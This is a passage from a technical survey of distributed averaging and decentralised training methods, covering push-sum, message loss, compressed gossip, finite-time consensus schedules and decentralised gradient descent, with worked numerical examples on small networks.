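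The learners can find balanced weights gradually. Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García describe a method where every learner adds up the weights on its incoming messages and on its own value. If the sum exceeds one, the learner divides its own weight by the sum and sends more away. If the sum is below one, the learner multiplies the fraction it sends away by the sum and keeps more. Each column of the weight matrix sums to one throughout, and on a strongly connected graph the row sums approach one. The learners can average their values while still adjusting the weights, because the total of the values never changes.

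### Push-sum

A simpler solution accepts unbalanced weights and corrects their effect. Kempe, Dobra and Gehrke (2003), in *Gossip-Based Computation of Aggregate Information*, study protocols of this kind for sums, averages and other statistics. The method for averages is called push-sum, and control engineers know it as ratio consensus. Each learner holds two numbers, a sum y_i that starts at x_i(0) and a weight z_i that starts at 1. In each round, learner i does the following:

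1. It divides both numbers into equal shares, one for itself and one for each learner that receives its messages.
2. It sends each receiver a share of the sum and a share of the weight.
3. It adds up the shares of the sum that it kept and received, which gives the new y_i, and does the same for z_i.
4. It takes y_i/z_i as its estimate of the mean.

On the line, the sums follow the earlier example in which the learners divided their values equally and the middle ones ended up with too much. The weights suffer the same distortion:

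| Round | Sums | Weights | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 12, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.17, 0.83 | 7.20, 5.14, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 5, 5, 2, 0 | 0.81, 1.19, 1.19, 0.81 | 6.21, 4.19, 1.67, 0 |
| 3 | 4.17, 4.83, 2.33, 0.67 | 0.80, 1.20, 1.20, 0.80 | 5.20, 4.03, 1.95, 0.83 |
| Limit | 2.4, 3.6, 3.6, 2.4 | 0.8, 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |

Let C be the matrix of shares. It is column-stochastic, and on a strongly connected graph every column of Cᵗ approaches the same vector π, whose entries sum to one. So y_i approaches π_i Σ_j x_j(0), and z_i approaches π_i n. The factor π_i cancels in the ratio y_i/z_i, which therefore approaches the exact mean, and learners can compute this ratio without π or n.

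The same calculation corrects the result in the earlier network, where an extra one-way link from learner 1 to learner 4 moved the agreed value from 3 to 4.8. Learner 1 now divides its numbers into three shares. The sums approach 1.38, 2.77, 4.15 and 3.69, and the weights approach 0.46, 0.92, 1.38 and 1.23, so all four ratios approach 3.

The protocol of Kempe and colleagues uses even fewer messages. Each learner keeps half of both numbers and sends the other half to one learner chosen at random from the whole network. The estimates converge exponentially fast. The shares can therefore change in every round, as long as each learner's shares add up to what it had.

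The weight adds only one number to each message, even for a model with a billion parameters, because all parameters use the same shares and therefore need only one weight. With other starting weights, the learners can compute other quantities. If learner 1 starts with a weight of 1 and the others with 0, the ratios approach the total, 12, instead of the mean. If every learner also starts with a sum of 1, the ratios approach the number of learners.

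### Senders who do not know their audience

Push-sum requires each learner to know how many others receive its messages. This number is available to a learner on a computer that opens its own connections, but may not be to one that sends by radio. Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis (2015), in *Fundamental limitations for anonymous distributed systems with broadcast communications*, prove that learners without this number need some other help to compute the mean. They consider learners that broadcast one message to all their receivers in each round, have no identifiers, and follow a deterministic rule. However much memory and computing power these learners have, they can compute only functions that depend on which values occur, not on how often. They can compute the minimum and the maximum, but not the mean.

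Two small networks illustrate the proof. In the first, three learners start with 12, 0 and 0, and each receives the messages of the other two. The mean is 4. The second network has a fourth learner that also starts with 12, so the mean is 6.

| Learner | Starting value | Receives from, in the first network | Receives from, in the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
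| 3 | 0 | 1 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| 4 | 12 | (absent) | 2 and 3 |

In the second network, learners 1 and 4 start with the same value and receive the same messages, so they always send the same messages. Learner 3 therefore cannot tell which of them it is receiving messages from. Learners 1, 2 and 3 receive the same messages in both networks in every round, so they arrive at the same answer in both. That answer must be wrong in at least one network, because the mean is 4 in one and 6 in the other.

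For each of the first three learners, the number of receivers differs by only one between the two networks, so knowing that number to within one is not enough. Accepting an approximate mean does not help either. As one case of a general family, Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis construct a network of 1,570 learners in which no learner has more than two senders or two receivers. If 36 learners start with 1 and the rest with 0, the mean is about 0.02. In another arrangement, 36 start with 0 and the rest with 1, and the mean is about 0.98. Any deterministic rule that settles on an answer in both cases gives the same answer.

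The theorem has several exceptions. Learners with unique identifiers can list each other's starting values, as in flooding. Random numbers can serve as makeshift identifiers, and some kinds of unsynchronised updates also work. The result matters mostly for sensor networks, because machines that train models together usually have addresses that can identify them.

### Surplus variables

In *Average Consensus on General Strongly Connected Digraphs*, Cai and Ishii (2012) reach the mean over one-way links without division. Each learner takes an ordinary weighted average of the values it receives and also keeps a second number, its surplus s_i, which starts at zero and records the changes to its value. On the line, one round of plain averaging moves the values from (12, 0, 0, 0) to (6, 4, 0, 0) and sets the surpluses to (6, −4, 0, 0). The values now sum to 10 instead of 12, and the surpluses sum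 to the missing 2.

In full, the update is

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + Σ_j a_ij (x_j(t) − x_i(t)) + ε s_i(t),

where a_ij is the weight on what learner i receives from learner j. Each learner also passes part of its surplus on to its receivers, adds what it gets from its senders, and subtracts the latest change in x_i. Values and surpluses together always have the same total. The small number ε feeds the surplus back into the values until none is left.

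For a small enough ε, this works on every strongly connected graph, balanced or not. Choosing ε is hard because a safe value depends on the whole network. Cai and Ishii's general bound, which they call rather conservative, limits ε to at most 10⁻²⁰ for ten learners. Push-sum has no such parameter, so it is easier to use when learners know how many receivers they have.

### Lost messages

A receiver cannot tell a missing link from a lost message, but only the lost message causes a problem. Chen and colleagues point out that the designer can still make the weights satisfy the row and column conditions when links change or learners communicate on a schedule. When a message is lost, however, the sender does not know that it should adjust its own update.

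Suppose the learners on the line use Metropolis weights of 1/3, and each learner replaces any missing value with its own. The table shows what happens if messages between learners 1 and 2 are lost in the first round and all later messages arrive.

| Lost in round 1 | Values after round 1 | Total | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8, 4, 0, 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Learner 1's message to learner 2 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 2 |
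| Learner 2's message to learner 1 | 12, 4, 0, 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Both | 12, 0, 0, 0 | 12 | 3 |

Learner 1 has moved towards learner 2 and decreased by 4, but learner 2 has not increased by 4. If both messages are lost, neither learner moves and the mean stays the same. In general, if learner i misses a message from learner j, the total changes by −w_ij(x_j − x_i). Early losses therefore cause most of the error in the mean, and losses between learners that already agree cause none.

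Vanka, Gupta and Haenggi (2009) study links that fail at random in each direction in *On Consensus over Stochastically Switching Directed Topologies*. The learners still agree, but on a random value. If the expected table is doubly stochastic, the expected final value is the exact mean, just as the outcomes 2 and 4 in the table average to 3. A single run can still end far from the mean, which matters because a group of learners usually trains its model only once.

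The condition on the expected table also matters. Vanka and colleagues simulate two learners whose messages arrive with probability 0.2 in one direction and 0.8 in the other, and find final values spread over a wide range. Links this unequal do not satisfy the condition, so even the average over many runs differs from the mean. The learner whose messages arrive more often has 80% of the influence on that average.

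Push-sum can lose part of the weight as well as part of the sum. *Push sum with transmission failures* (2015) proves that the learners still agree, though possibly on a random value. If learner 1's first message on the line is lost, a sum of 6 and a weight of 0.5 are lost with it. The remaining sum is 6 and the remaining weight is 3.5, so the learners agree on 1.71. If learner 2's first message to learner 1 is lost instead, only a weight of 1/3 is lost, and they agree on 3.27. Losing both messages also causes an error here, because each sender has already given its share away, and the learners agree on 1.89.

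### Repair by running sums

Acknowledgements and retransmission solve the problem if the learners can wait for them. Another solution is to make each message include everything that earlier messages should have delivered. Almeida, Baquero and colleagues (2011), in *Fault-Tolerant Aggregation*, do this for two-way links. Instead of sending this round's share, learner i sends neighbour j the running sum of all the shares it has ever assigned to j. It then computes its value from scratch as

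starting value + running sums received − running sums sent.

If a message is lost, the receiver uses the previous running sum until a newer one arrives.

Under this protocol, each learner on the line gives a quarter of its current value to each neighbour. Learner 1 first sends learner 2 the number 3 and lowers its own value to 9. If the message is lost, the values are (9, 0, 0, 0) and the total is 3 too low. In the next round, learner 1 adds a quarter of 9, which is 2.25, to the earlier 3 and sends the running sum of 5.25. If this message arrives, learner 2 receives both shares, the values become (6.75, 5.25, 0, 0), and the total is 12 again.

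The repair is incomplete while losses continue, because some recent shares are always missing. Almeida and colleagues prove that if each message is lost with probability f, the expected estimate ends up between (1 − f) times the mean and the mean itself, apart from a small convergence error. So a loss rate of 10% could lower the expected estimate by up to 10%. In simulations, they remove this bias by having the receiver extrapolate the missing running sum from earlier ones. Flow-Updating, the older method they build on, also showed no bias in their tests but had no proof of convergence.

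Running sums work well with push-sum, where the learners keep one for the sums and one for the weights. In the long run, the missing shares have the same ratio of sum to weight as the shares that have arrived, so leaving out the missing sums and weights does not bias the estimates. Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García point to versions of ratio consensus that handle lost and delayed messages.

This protection requires extra memory. In the protocol by Almeida and colleagues, a middle learner on the line stores its starting model, its current model and two running sums for each of its two neighbours. For a model with a billion four-byte parameters, that takes 24 gigabytes instead of 4. The running sums also grow with every round if the mean is not zero, so at low precision, rounding would eventually erase the small differences that matter.

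In return, Flow-Updating lets the learners correct for departures. If learner 1 crashes, learner 2 can delete its record of everything the two have exchanged. The exchanges among the remaining learners cancel out, so their total returns to the sum of their own starting values. Ordinary averaging can't make this correction, because the departing learner takes its current value with it while the others keep what it has already passed on.

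### Noisy messages

Messages can also arrive with small errors. Suppose each learner's update contains a random error e_i(t) with average zero and standard deviation σ, independent across learners and rounds. In each round, the mean of the values shifts by the average of the n errors, and later rounds don't correct the shift. The mean therefore follows a random walk, with standard deviation σ√(t/n) after t rounds.

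Averaging keeps removing the disagreement, so it does not grow in the same way. On the line with weights of 1/3 and σ = 0.1, the root mean square distance from the current mean settles at about 0.11, while the standard deviation of the mean reaches 0.5 after 100 rounds and 5 after 10,000. The learners would agree closely on a value that could be far from their original mean.

The learners can limit the effect of noise in their neighbours' values by giving those values less and less weight over time. Chen and colleagues report that, with suitable weights, the learners converge to a shared value that equals the true mean on average but generally differs from it in any single run. The learners can also mix their starting values back into their updates, which keeps the mean from drifting indefinitely.

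### Rounded and compressed messages

Unlike channel noise, rounding error is something the sender can compute exactly. Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi (2019), in *Decentralized Stochastic Optimization and Gossip Algorithms with Compressed Communication*, review two simple schemes that do not use this information. Let Q(x) be the compressed form of x, such as x rounded to fewer bits or a small selection of its entries.

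In one scheme, learner i moves by w_ij(Q(x_j) − x_i) for each neighbour j. The two ends of a link no longer make opposite changes, so the mean drifts. On the line with weights of 1/3 and rounding to whole numbers, the first two rounds are exact and give (6.67, 4, 1.33, 0). In the third round, learner 4 treats learner 3's 1.33 as 1 and gains only 0.33, while learner 3 gives up 0.44, so the total falls to 11.89. (Learner 2 also receives rounded values, 7 and 1, but its two errors cancel.)

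The other scheme also rounds the learner's own value when computing the difference, then moves the unrounded value by w_ij(Q(x_j) − Q(x_i)). Opposite changes now cancel, so the mean stays at 3, but the learners never fully agree. In the same example, they stop after 12 rounds at (3.33, 3, 3, 2.67), because all four values round to 3 and the computed differences are zero. With random rounding, the values would keep fluctuating around the mean.

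CHOCO-Gossip, the method that Koloskova and colleagues propose, compresses only what has changed. Every learner i has a public copy of its model, x̂_i, which starts at zero and which its neighbours also track. Each round has three steps:

1. Learner i computes q_i = Q(x_i − x̂_i), the compressed difference between its model and its public copy, and sends it to its neighbours.
2. Learner i and its neighbours all add q_i to the public copy x̂_i.
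3. Learner i updates its model: x_i ← x_i + γ Σ_j w_ij (x̂_j − x̂_i).

The step size γ is at most 1. The weights are symmetric and both ends of a link use the same public copies, so the changes at the two ends cancel and the mean stays the same. As the learners converge, the public copies approach the models, so the differences that Q compresses shrink towards zero, along with the compression errors.

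As an example, suppose Q rounds each number toward zero to the nearest power of two and keeps its sign, so that 12 becomes 8 and −3 becomes −2. The table below shows the steps for the learners on the line with γ = 1 and weights of 1/3. The last column gives the distance when they use exact messages.

| Round | Public copies | Models | Distance from mean | With exact messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
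| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 12, 0, 0, 0 | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| 1 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 9.33, 2.67, 0, 0 | 3.82 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 9, 2, 0, 0 | 7, 4.33, 0.67, 0 | 2.84 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 7, 4, 0.5, 0 | 6, 4.17, 1.67, 0.17 | 2.25 | 2.05 |

The total stays at 12 throughout, even though no message carries more than a sign and a power of two.

Convergence depends on a measure of compression quality, ω. It is a number above 0 and at most 1 for which the average squared error satisfies

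E‖Q(x) − x‖² ≤ (1 − ω)‖x‖².

Exact messages have ω = 1, and sending k of a model's d entries gives ω = k/d. The error has to be small relative to the message. Rounding to whole numbers violates this condition because it turns every number with magnitude below one half into zero, so CHOCO-Gossip could get stuck like the simpler schemes.

Let δ now stand for the spectral gap, and let e_t be the expected sum of two squared distances, from the models to the mean and from the models to their public copies. For a suitable γ, Koloskova and colleagues prove that

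e_t ≤ (1 − δ²ω/82)ᵗ e_0.

The learners therefore approach the exact mean at an exponential rate for any ω above zero. Earlier methods with a fixed level of compression only came near the mean, and the methods that reached it had to send increasingly precise messages.

The guaranteed rate is very slow, since it contains δ² where exact averaging has δ. For the line with the power-of-two messages, where ω = 3/4, the distance is guaranteed to shrink a thousandfold after about 40,000 rounds, while exact messages take 32. The theorem's step size γ is also tiny, at about 6 × 10⁻⁷ for a ring of 25 learners that use weights of 1/3 and send 1% of their entries. In an experiment on a ring of that size, Koloskova and colleagues used γ = 0.011.

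In that experiment, each learner started with a vector of 2,000 numbers. With each number rounded to 8 bits, CHOCO-Gossip needed as many rounds as exact averaging and sent much less data. The two simpler schemes stalled at errors of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, and the error of the one that does not preserve the mean then began to grow. When learners sent a random 1% of their entries, one of the simpler schemes drove all the values to zero and the other diverged. CHOCO-Gossip still converged but took about 100 times as many rounds, so the total traffic was about the same as without compression. Compression can help more when learners train between rounds than when they only average, and researchers have since applied compressed gossip to language models.

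CHOCO-Gossip solves the problem of inexact messages but needs reliable links. If a compressed difference is lost, the sender and the receiver hold different versions of the same public copy, their changes no longer cancel, and the mean can shift. A new neighbour has to receive the full public copy before it can use later differences. With reliable links, however many neighbours a learner has, it needs to store only three vectors: its model, its own public copy and the weighted sum of its neighbours' public copies.

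## From 2007: the exact mean in a fixed number of rounds

Most of the methods so far bring the learners closer and closer to the mean without reaching it. With a fixed W, t rounds multiply a pattern of disagreement with eigenvalue λ by λᵗ, which is zero only if λ is zero. On the line of four with weights of 1/2, the three patterns of disagreement have eigenvalues 0.707, 0 and −0.707, so the first round removes one of them completely and the other two only shrink.

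For a fixed W to give the exact mean from any starting values, all the eigenvalues of W − J must be zero. A symmetric W meets this condition only if it equals J, which requires a link between every pair of learners. An asymmetric W can meet it with fewer links, as in the earlier four-learner example, where W² = J and the links form a de Bruijn graph. Kibangou (2012), in *Graph Laplacian based Matrix Design for Finite-Time Distributed Average Consensus*, cites a result that such graphs give the exact mean if the number of learners is a power of the number of links leaving each one, including any link to itself. On most other graphs, the learners have to change their weights or partners between rounds, or calculate the limit from the values they have held.

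### A different step size in each round

Kibangou keeps the links fixed and changes the step size. If L has D distinct non-zero eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_D, round k uses the table

W_k = I − L/λ_k.

This round multiplies a pattern with Laplacian eigenvalue λ by 1 − λ/λ_k, which is zero when λ = λ_k. The mean has eigenvalue 0, so no round changes it. After one round for each distinct non-zero eigenvalue, only the mean is left:

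W_D ⋯ W_2 W_1 = J.

On the line of four, the non-zero eigenvalues are 2, 2 + √2 and 2 − √2, so the steps are 1/2, 1/(2 + √2) ≈ 0.293 and 1/(2 − √2) ≈ 1.707. The learners can use them in any order:

| Round | Step | Values | Step in another order | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 12, 0, 0, 0 | | 12, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 1.707 | −8.49, 20.49, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.293 | 6, 4.243, 1.757, 0 | 1/2 | 6, −4.24, 10.24, 0 |
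| 3 | 1.707 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.293 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |

No method could be faster, because information takes three rounds to cross the line. The same holds for longer lines, where n learners need n − 1 rounds. The earlier lower bound of order n² does not apply, since it covers only methods that repeat the same rule in every round. Chebyshev acceleration also varies its coefficients, but it only reduces the disagreement, whereas these steps remove it.

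The number of rounds equals the number of distinct nonzero eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, which is 50 for a ring of 100 learners. *Step-size sequence design for finite-time average consensus in secure wireless sensor networks* applies the same step-size idea to distance-regular graphs, a highly symmetric family that includes rings, and reaches the mean in as many rounds as the graph's diameter. Kibangou's example, a lattice of 27 learners, takes three rounds. An irregular network of n learners usually has n − 1 distinct nonzero eigenvalues, so it needs n − 1 rounds even if its diameter is small.

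The learners also need accurate eigenvalues. On the line of four, overestimating the largest one by 1% leaves about 3.4% of the corresponding pattern. On a line of 100, a 0.1% error in the largest eigenvalue roughly doubles that pattern. Kibangou's error bound also shows that the largest eigenvalues need the most accurate estimates. Tran and Kibangou let the learners estimate the eigenvalues themselves by searching together for step sizes whose tables multiply to J. In *Learned Finite-Time Consensus for Distributed Optimization* (2024), the learners find the tables directly, without knowing the layout of the network.

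A large step can also magnify rounding errors from earlier rounds. Suppose every update on the line of four adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The expected total squared error after three rounds is about 36σ² for the first order in the table and 7σ² for the second, even though the second produces larger values along the way. In Kibangou's example, a ring of six, a better order reduces the contribution of earlier rounds from 20σ² to 3.5σ². On a line of 100, using the steps from largest to smallest magnifies one pattern about 10⁴⁸ times before later rounds cancel it. Double-precision numbers have only about 16 digits, so the mean would be lost. The reverse order magnifies rounding errors from the middle of the run just as much. Mixing large and small steps limits this growth.

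### Calculating the mean from past values

The learners can instead keep W fixed and work out where their values are heading. In 2007, Sundaram and Hadjicostis, in *Finite-Time Distributed Consensus in Graphs with Time-Invariant Topologies*, showed that each learner can do this from its own past values. On the line with weights of 1/2, the formula is

mean = 2x_i(3) − x_i(1).

Starting from (12, 0, 0, 0), the learners hold (6, 6, 0, 0) after one round and (4.5, 4.5, 1.5, 1.5) after three. Learner 1 calculates 2 × 4.5 − 6 = 3, and learner 4 calculates 2 × 1.5 − 0 = 3.

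The formula comes from the minimal polynomial of W, the polynomial q of lowest degree, with leading coefficient 1, for which q(W) = 0. For a symmetric W, it is the product of (t − λ) over the distinct eigenvalues. On this line,

q(t) = (t − 1)(t³ − t/2).

Dividing by t − 1 leaves p(t) = t³ − t/2. If a learner replaces each power tᵏ with its value x_i(k), every pattern of disagreement cancels, because p is zero at its eigenvalue. The mean remains, multiplied by p(1) = 1/2. In general, if β_k are the coefficients of p,

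mean = Σ_k β_k x_i(k) / Σ_k β_k.

Sundaram and Hadjicostis illustrate this with Xiao and Boyd's network of 8 learners. Its optimal weights give W only five distinct eigenvalues besides 1, so five rounds are enough. After five rounds the learners' values still range from about 2.91 to 3.17, but each learner can calculate the exact mean, 2.9715. Kibangou's steps need six rounds on the same network because its Laplacian has six distinct non-zero eigenvalues. The number of rounds therefore depends on the weights. In *Speeding up finite-time consensus via minimal polynomial of a weighted graph*, Wang and Ong (2017) search numerically for weights that reduce it.

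A learner can multiply each new value by the right coefficient and add the result to a running sum, so it needs memory for only one extra model instead of its whole history. Some learners can also finish early. In a star, the hub can calculate the mean after one round and the others after two. A learner that finishes early can send its neighbours the answer, marked as final.

If nobody knows the whole network, the learners can find the coefficients by experiment. Sundaram and Hadjicostis have them do n runs of n averaging rounds each, starting each run from a new set of random numbers. Each learner then looks for the shortest linear relation that its own values satisfy in all the runs. For 100 learners this takes 10,000 rounds, but each message is a single number instead of a model, and the coefficients remain valid as long as W does not change.

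*Decentralised final value theorem for discrete-time LTI systems* (Yuan, Stan and colleagues, 2009) studies how few rounds are enough when the network is unknown. A learner can usually find the relation in a single run from the changes in its value. For example, the value of learner 1 on the line changes by −6, 0, −1.5, 0, −0.75, 0 and −0.375 in the first seven rounds. From the fourth round on, each change is half the change two rounds earlier, which gives the coefficients of p. Learning the relation takes seven rounds, and later runs over the same links take three.

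The method also works with one-way links. In *Distributed Optimization and Learning for Automated Stepsize Selection with Finite Time Coordination* (2025), Rikos, Bastianello and colleagues combine it with push-sum. Each learner applies the coefficients to its past sums and its past weights, then divides the first result by the second. The learners use this to coordinate their models and step sizes during training, since different step sizes can make training diverge. *Laplacian-based matrix design for finite-time average consensus in digraphs* (2018) adapts eigenvalue-based steps to one-way links, also by running two sums.

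Extrapolation is just as sensitive on long lines. The values the learners exchange stay within their original range, but the final formula subtracts huge multiples of them. For a line of 100 learners with weights of 1/2, some coefficients exceed 10³⁴, so ordinary rounding makes the answer useless. Both methods suit small networks and larger ones with few distinct eigenvalues.

### Choosing the partners in advance

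If the learners can choose their links, they can compute the exact mean without eigenvalues or large coefficients. Adding a link between learners 1 and 4 turns the line into a ring. Learners 1 and 2 can then average their values while 3 and 4 do the same, which gives (6, 6, 0, 0). Next, learner 2 averages with 3 and learner 1 with 4, so all four hold the mean, 3.

The one-peer exponential graph extends this idea to larger networks. The learners stand in a circle, and in successive rounds each one averages its value with that of the learner 1, 2, 4, 8, … places ahead. With eight learners, three rounds are enough:

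| Round | Distance | Values of learners 1 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

With eight learners, each holds the average of two neighbouring starting values after the first round. The second round combines two of these averages into an average of four values, and the third combines two averages of four into the average of all eight. *Exponential Graph is Provably Efficient for Decentralized Deep Training* (Ying, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) proves that log₂ n rounds give the exact mean whenever the number of learners, n, is a power of two.

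With six learners, three rounds again combine eight places on the circle, so two learners count twice. Their starting values get weights of 1/4 and the other four get 1/8. More rounds cannot fix this, because t rounds of halving produce only weights that are whole multiples of 1/2ᵗ, and 1/6 is never one of them. Ying and colleagues tested other sizes numerically and found no exceptions.

The one-peer schedule needs far fewer messages than the static version of the graph, in which each learner uses all its links in every round. With 32 learners, the static graph requires five messages per learner per round and has a contraction factor of 2/3, so reducing the error a thousandfold takes 18 rounds and 90 messages per learner. The one-peer schedule reaches the exact mean after five rounds and five messages per learner.

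Ying and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images. Each learner was a server with eight GPUs. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly and the training time in hours.

| Graph | Accuracy, 4 servers | Hours | Accuracy, 32 servers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 76.13 | 11.6 | 75.58 | 1.8 |
| Grid | 76.08 | 11.6 | 75.76 | 2.0 |
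| Random pairs | 75.96 | 11.1 | 75.83 | 1.5 |
| Static exponential | 76.21 | 11.6 | 76.28 | 2.5 |
| One-peer exponential | 76.28 | 11.1 | 76.30 | 1.5 |

With four servers, the choice of graph hardly matters. With 32, the one-peer schedule is as fast as random pairs and as accurate as the static graph. It is only 0.7 percentage points more accurate than the ring, but the reported spread between runs is less than 0.1. In a separate test with eight servers, the one-peer schedule took 5.7 hours, compared with 7.0 for training with exact averaging at every step, and was slightly more accurate.

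### Schedules for any number of learners

The number of learners in a network is rarely a power of two, such as 16 or 32. *Beyond Exponential Graph* (Takezawa, Sato and colleagues, 2023) proposes the Base-(k+1) graph, a schedule that works for any number of learners n and gives each learner at most k partners per round. It reaches the exact mean in at most 2 log_{k+1}(n) + 2 rounds.

If n has only small prime factors, the learners can average in small groups, with one round for each factor. Twelve learners, for example, form a 2 × 2 × 3 block and average along each side in turn, so each learner has one or two partners per round. *On graphs with finite-time consensus and their use in gradient tracking* (2023) presents a related family of graphs, p-peer hyper-cuboids. This approach doesn't help when n is prime, because all the learners would have to average together in one round.

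To get around this, Takezawa and colleagues split the learners into groups whose sizes are easy to average. Five learners with k = 1 form a group of four and a group of one. Suppose they start with 12, 0, 0, 0 and 8, so the mean is 4:

| Round | Pairs | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 | Learner 4 | Learner 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
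| 2 | 1–3, 2–4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 1–2, 3–4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1–3, 2–4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the third round, learners 4 and 5 give each other's values a weight of 4/5 and their own a weight of 1/5. Learner 5 reaches the mean. Learner 4 overshoots to 7, which raises its group's average from 3 to 4. The weight of 4/5 also introduces the factor of five that halving alone cannot produce.

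Learners need fewer rounds if each can average with more partners in each round. For 25 learners with one partner each, the bound is 11 rounds. With four partners each, two rounds are enough, because the learners can form a 5 × 5 square and average first along the rows, then along the columns.

Takezawa and colleagues trained image classifiers with 25 learners on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. When the learners held very different kinds of images, the one-partner schedule matched or beat the final accuracy of every existing graph they tried, including the static exponential graph. Schedules with two to four partners were more accurate still. The differences were small when the learners had similar data. The one-partner schedule consistently beat the one-peer exponential graph with 21 to 25 learners, but they were about equal with 16, a power of two. This pattern supports the explanation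 that the gain comes from exact averaging. However, all the experiments ran on one server with eight GPUs, so they do not show how much time the schedules would save on a real network.

### Approximate schedules and recent results

A schedule can also be nearly exact, for instance because of errors in the estimated eigenvalues. Fainman and Vlaski (2025), in *Decentralized Learning with Approximate Finite-Time Consensus*, measure the error of a τ-round schedule by

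ε = ‖W_τ ⋯ W_2 W_1 − J‖,

which is zero for an exact schedule. They analyse gradient tracking, a training method in which the learners average estimates of the gradient as well as their models. Their bound on the final error grows as ε rises, because it contains 1/(1 − ε)². In simulations with 16 learners on a line and a schedule of 15 rounds, larger values of ε did lead to larger final errors.

Even with an exact schedule, the learners' models drift apart before the schedule ends, because the learners keep training and a single round may connect only some of them. Longer schedules allow more drift, which is why the bound contains τ². Fainman and Vlaski compared exact schedules on different graphs of 16 learners and found that training was slower with the longer ones. They tested a small classifier with ten input features, so the size of the effect in large models remains unclear. *On the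 Convergence of Decentralized Stochastic Gradient-Tracking with Finite-Time Consensus* (Fainman and Vlaski, 2025) extends the analysis to any repeating sequence of tables.

Learners can avoid the drift by averaging exactly before training begins. In *NBCLT* (Pan, Yang and Yang, 2026), every learner computes a gradient at the same starting model. The learners average these gradients exactly, so that they all start with the same estimate of the overall gradient, and use ordinary averaging from then on. The exact step happens only once, and the amount of extra communication it requires depends on the network.

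*Average Consensus with Dynamic Quantization Framing and Finite-Time Termination* (2025) addresses how nodes connected by one-way links can compute the average with rounded messages and stop after a finite time.

### Which networks allow a schedule

Ying and colleagues intend their schedule for data centres, where the operator can decide which machines communicate. They explicitly exclude wireless networks whose links cannot change freely. Machines on the internet can also follow such a schedule, but radio sensors that reach only nearby devices cannot, and the same is true of expanders.

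Some fixed networks do contain the necessary links. *G Method and Finite-Time Consensus* (Păun, 2025) shows that 2ᵐ learners can average exactly in m rounds if their links include an m-dimensional hypercube. In a hypercube, each learner has a label of m binary digits and a link to every learner whose label differs in one digit. Each round uses a different digit, and every learner averages its model with that of the neighbor whose label differs in that digit. A 4 × 4 torus is a four-dimensional hypercube, so its 16 learners need only four rounds, compared with 14 for a thousandfold reduction with Metropolis weights.

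On other fixed networks, the number of rounds must be at least the diameter. Fainman and Vlaski cite an upper limit of twice the radius, where the radius is the distance from the most central learner to the one furthest from it. For the line of 16, the lower limit is 15 rounds and the upper limit is 16.

All these methods also need the links to work as planned. If both learners in a pair miss an exchange, the next complete cycle of the schedule still gives the exact mean, but if only one of their two messages is lost, the result can shift. In the eight-learner example, losing learner 1's first message would make the learners later agree on 0.5 instead of 1. Extrapolation cannot recover from a missed exchange this way, because its coefficients assume a fixed W. If the link between learners 2 and 3 on the line of four fails after the first round, learners 1 and 2 calculate a mean of 6, and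 learners 3 and 4 calculate 0.

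## 2009 to 2020: averaging while the models are still training

Averaging is easiest to analyse when the learners start from fixed values, because the mean they are computing stays the same. During training, the mean changes in every round because each learner keeps updating its model to fit its own data. If the learners' data differ, these updates also move the models apart, which averaging counteracts.

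### Decentralised gradient descent

The standard combination of the two is decentralised gradient descent, which Nedić and Ozdaglar (2009), in *Distributed subgradient methods for multi-agent optimization*, study on networks whose links can change. The learners look for the model that minimises the average of their cost functions, here called losses: (1/n) Σ_i f_i(x). In each round, learner i computes

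x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) − α∇f_i(x_i(t)),

where ∇f_i is the gradient of its loss and α is the step size. The update that Tsitsiklis, Bertsekas and Athans analysed in 1986 has the same form once the delays are left out, but their processors all minimised the same function.

Yuan, Ling and Yin (2013), in *On the Convergence of Decentralized Gradient Descent*, work out how the mean model x̄ moves. Averaging the update over all learners gives

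x̄(t+1) = (1/n) Σ_j (Σ_i w_ij) x_j(t) − (α/n) Σ_i ∇f_i(x_i(t)).

The inner sum is the total of column j of W. If W is doubly stochastic, it equals one, and the first term is just the old mean:

x̄(t+1) = x̄(t) − α · (1/n) Σ_i ∇f_i(x_i(t)).

The mean model therefore follows the average gradient, in which every learner counts equally. This is almost ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, except that each learner computes its gradient at its own model instead of at the mean.

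In the earlier line of four learners, suppose the one at one end has the loss (x − 12)²/2 and the others have x²/2. Plain averaging brought them close to 2.4. With weights of 1/3, which make W doubly stochastic, their mean settles at 3, which minimizes the average loss. The individual learners stop at 5.20, 3.16, 2.06 and 1.59 when α = 0.1, and closer to 3 when α = 0.01, at 3.30, 3.04, 2.87 and 2.79.

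### Why the learners stop short of agreement

Two learners are enough to show the problem. Learner 1 has the loss (x − 12)²/2 and learner 2 has x²/2, so the average loss is lowest at 6. Both use weights of 1/2 and α = 0.1, and each starts at its own optimum.

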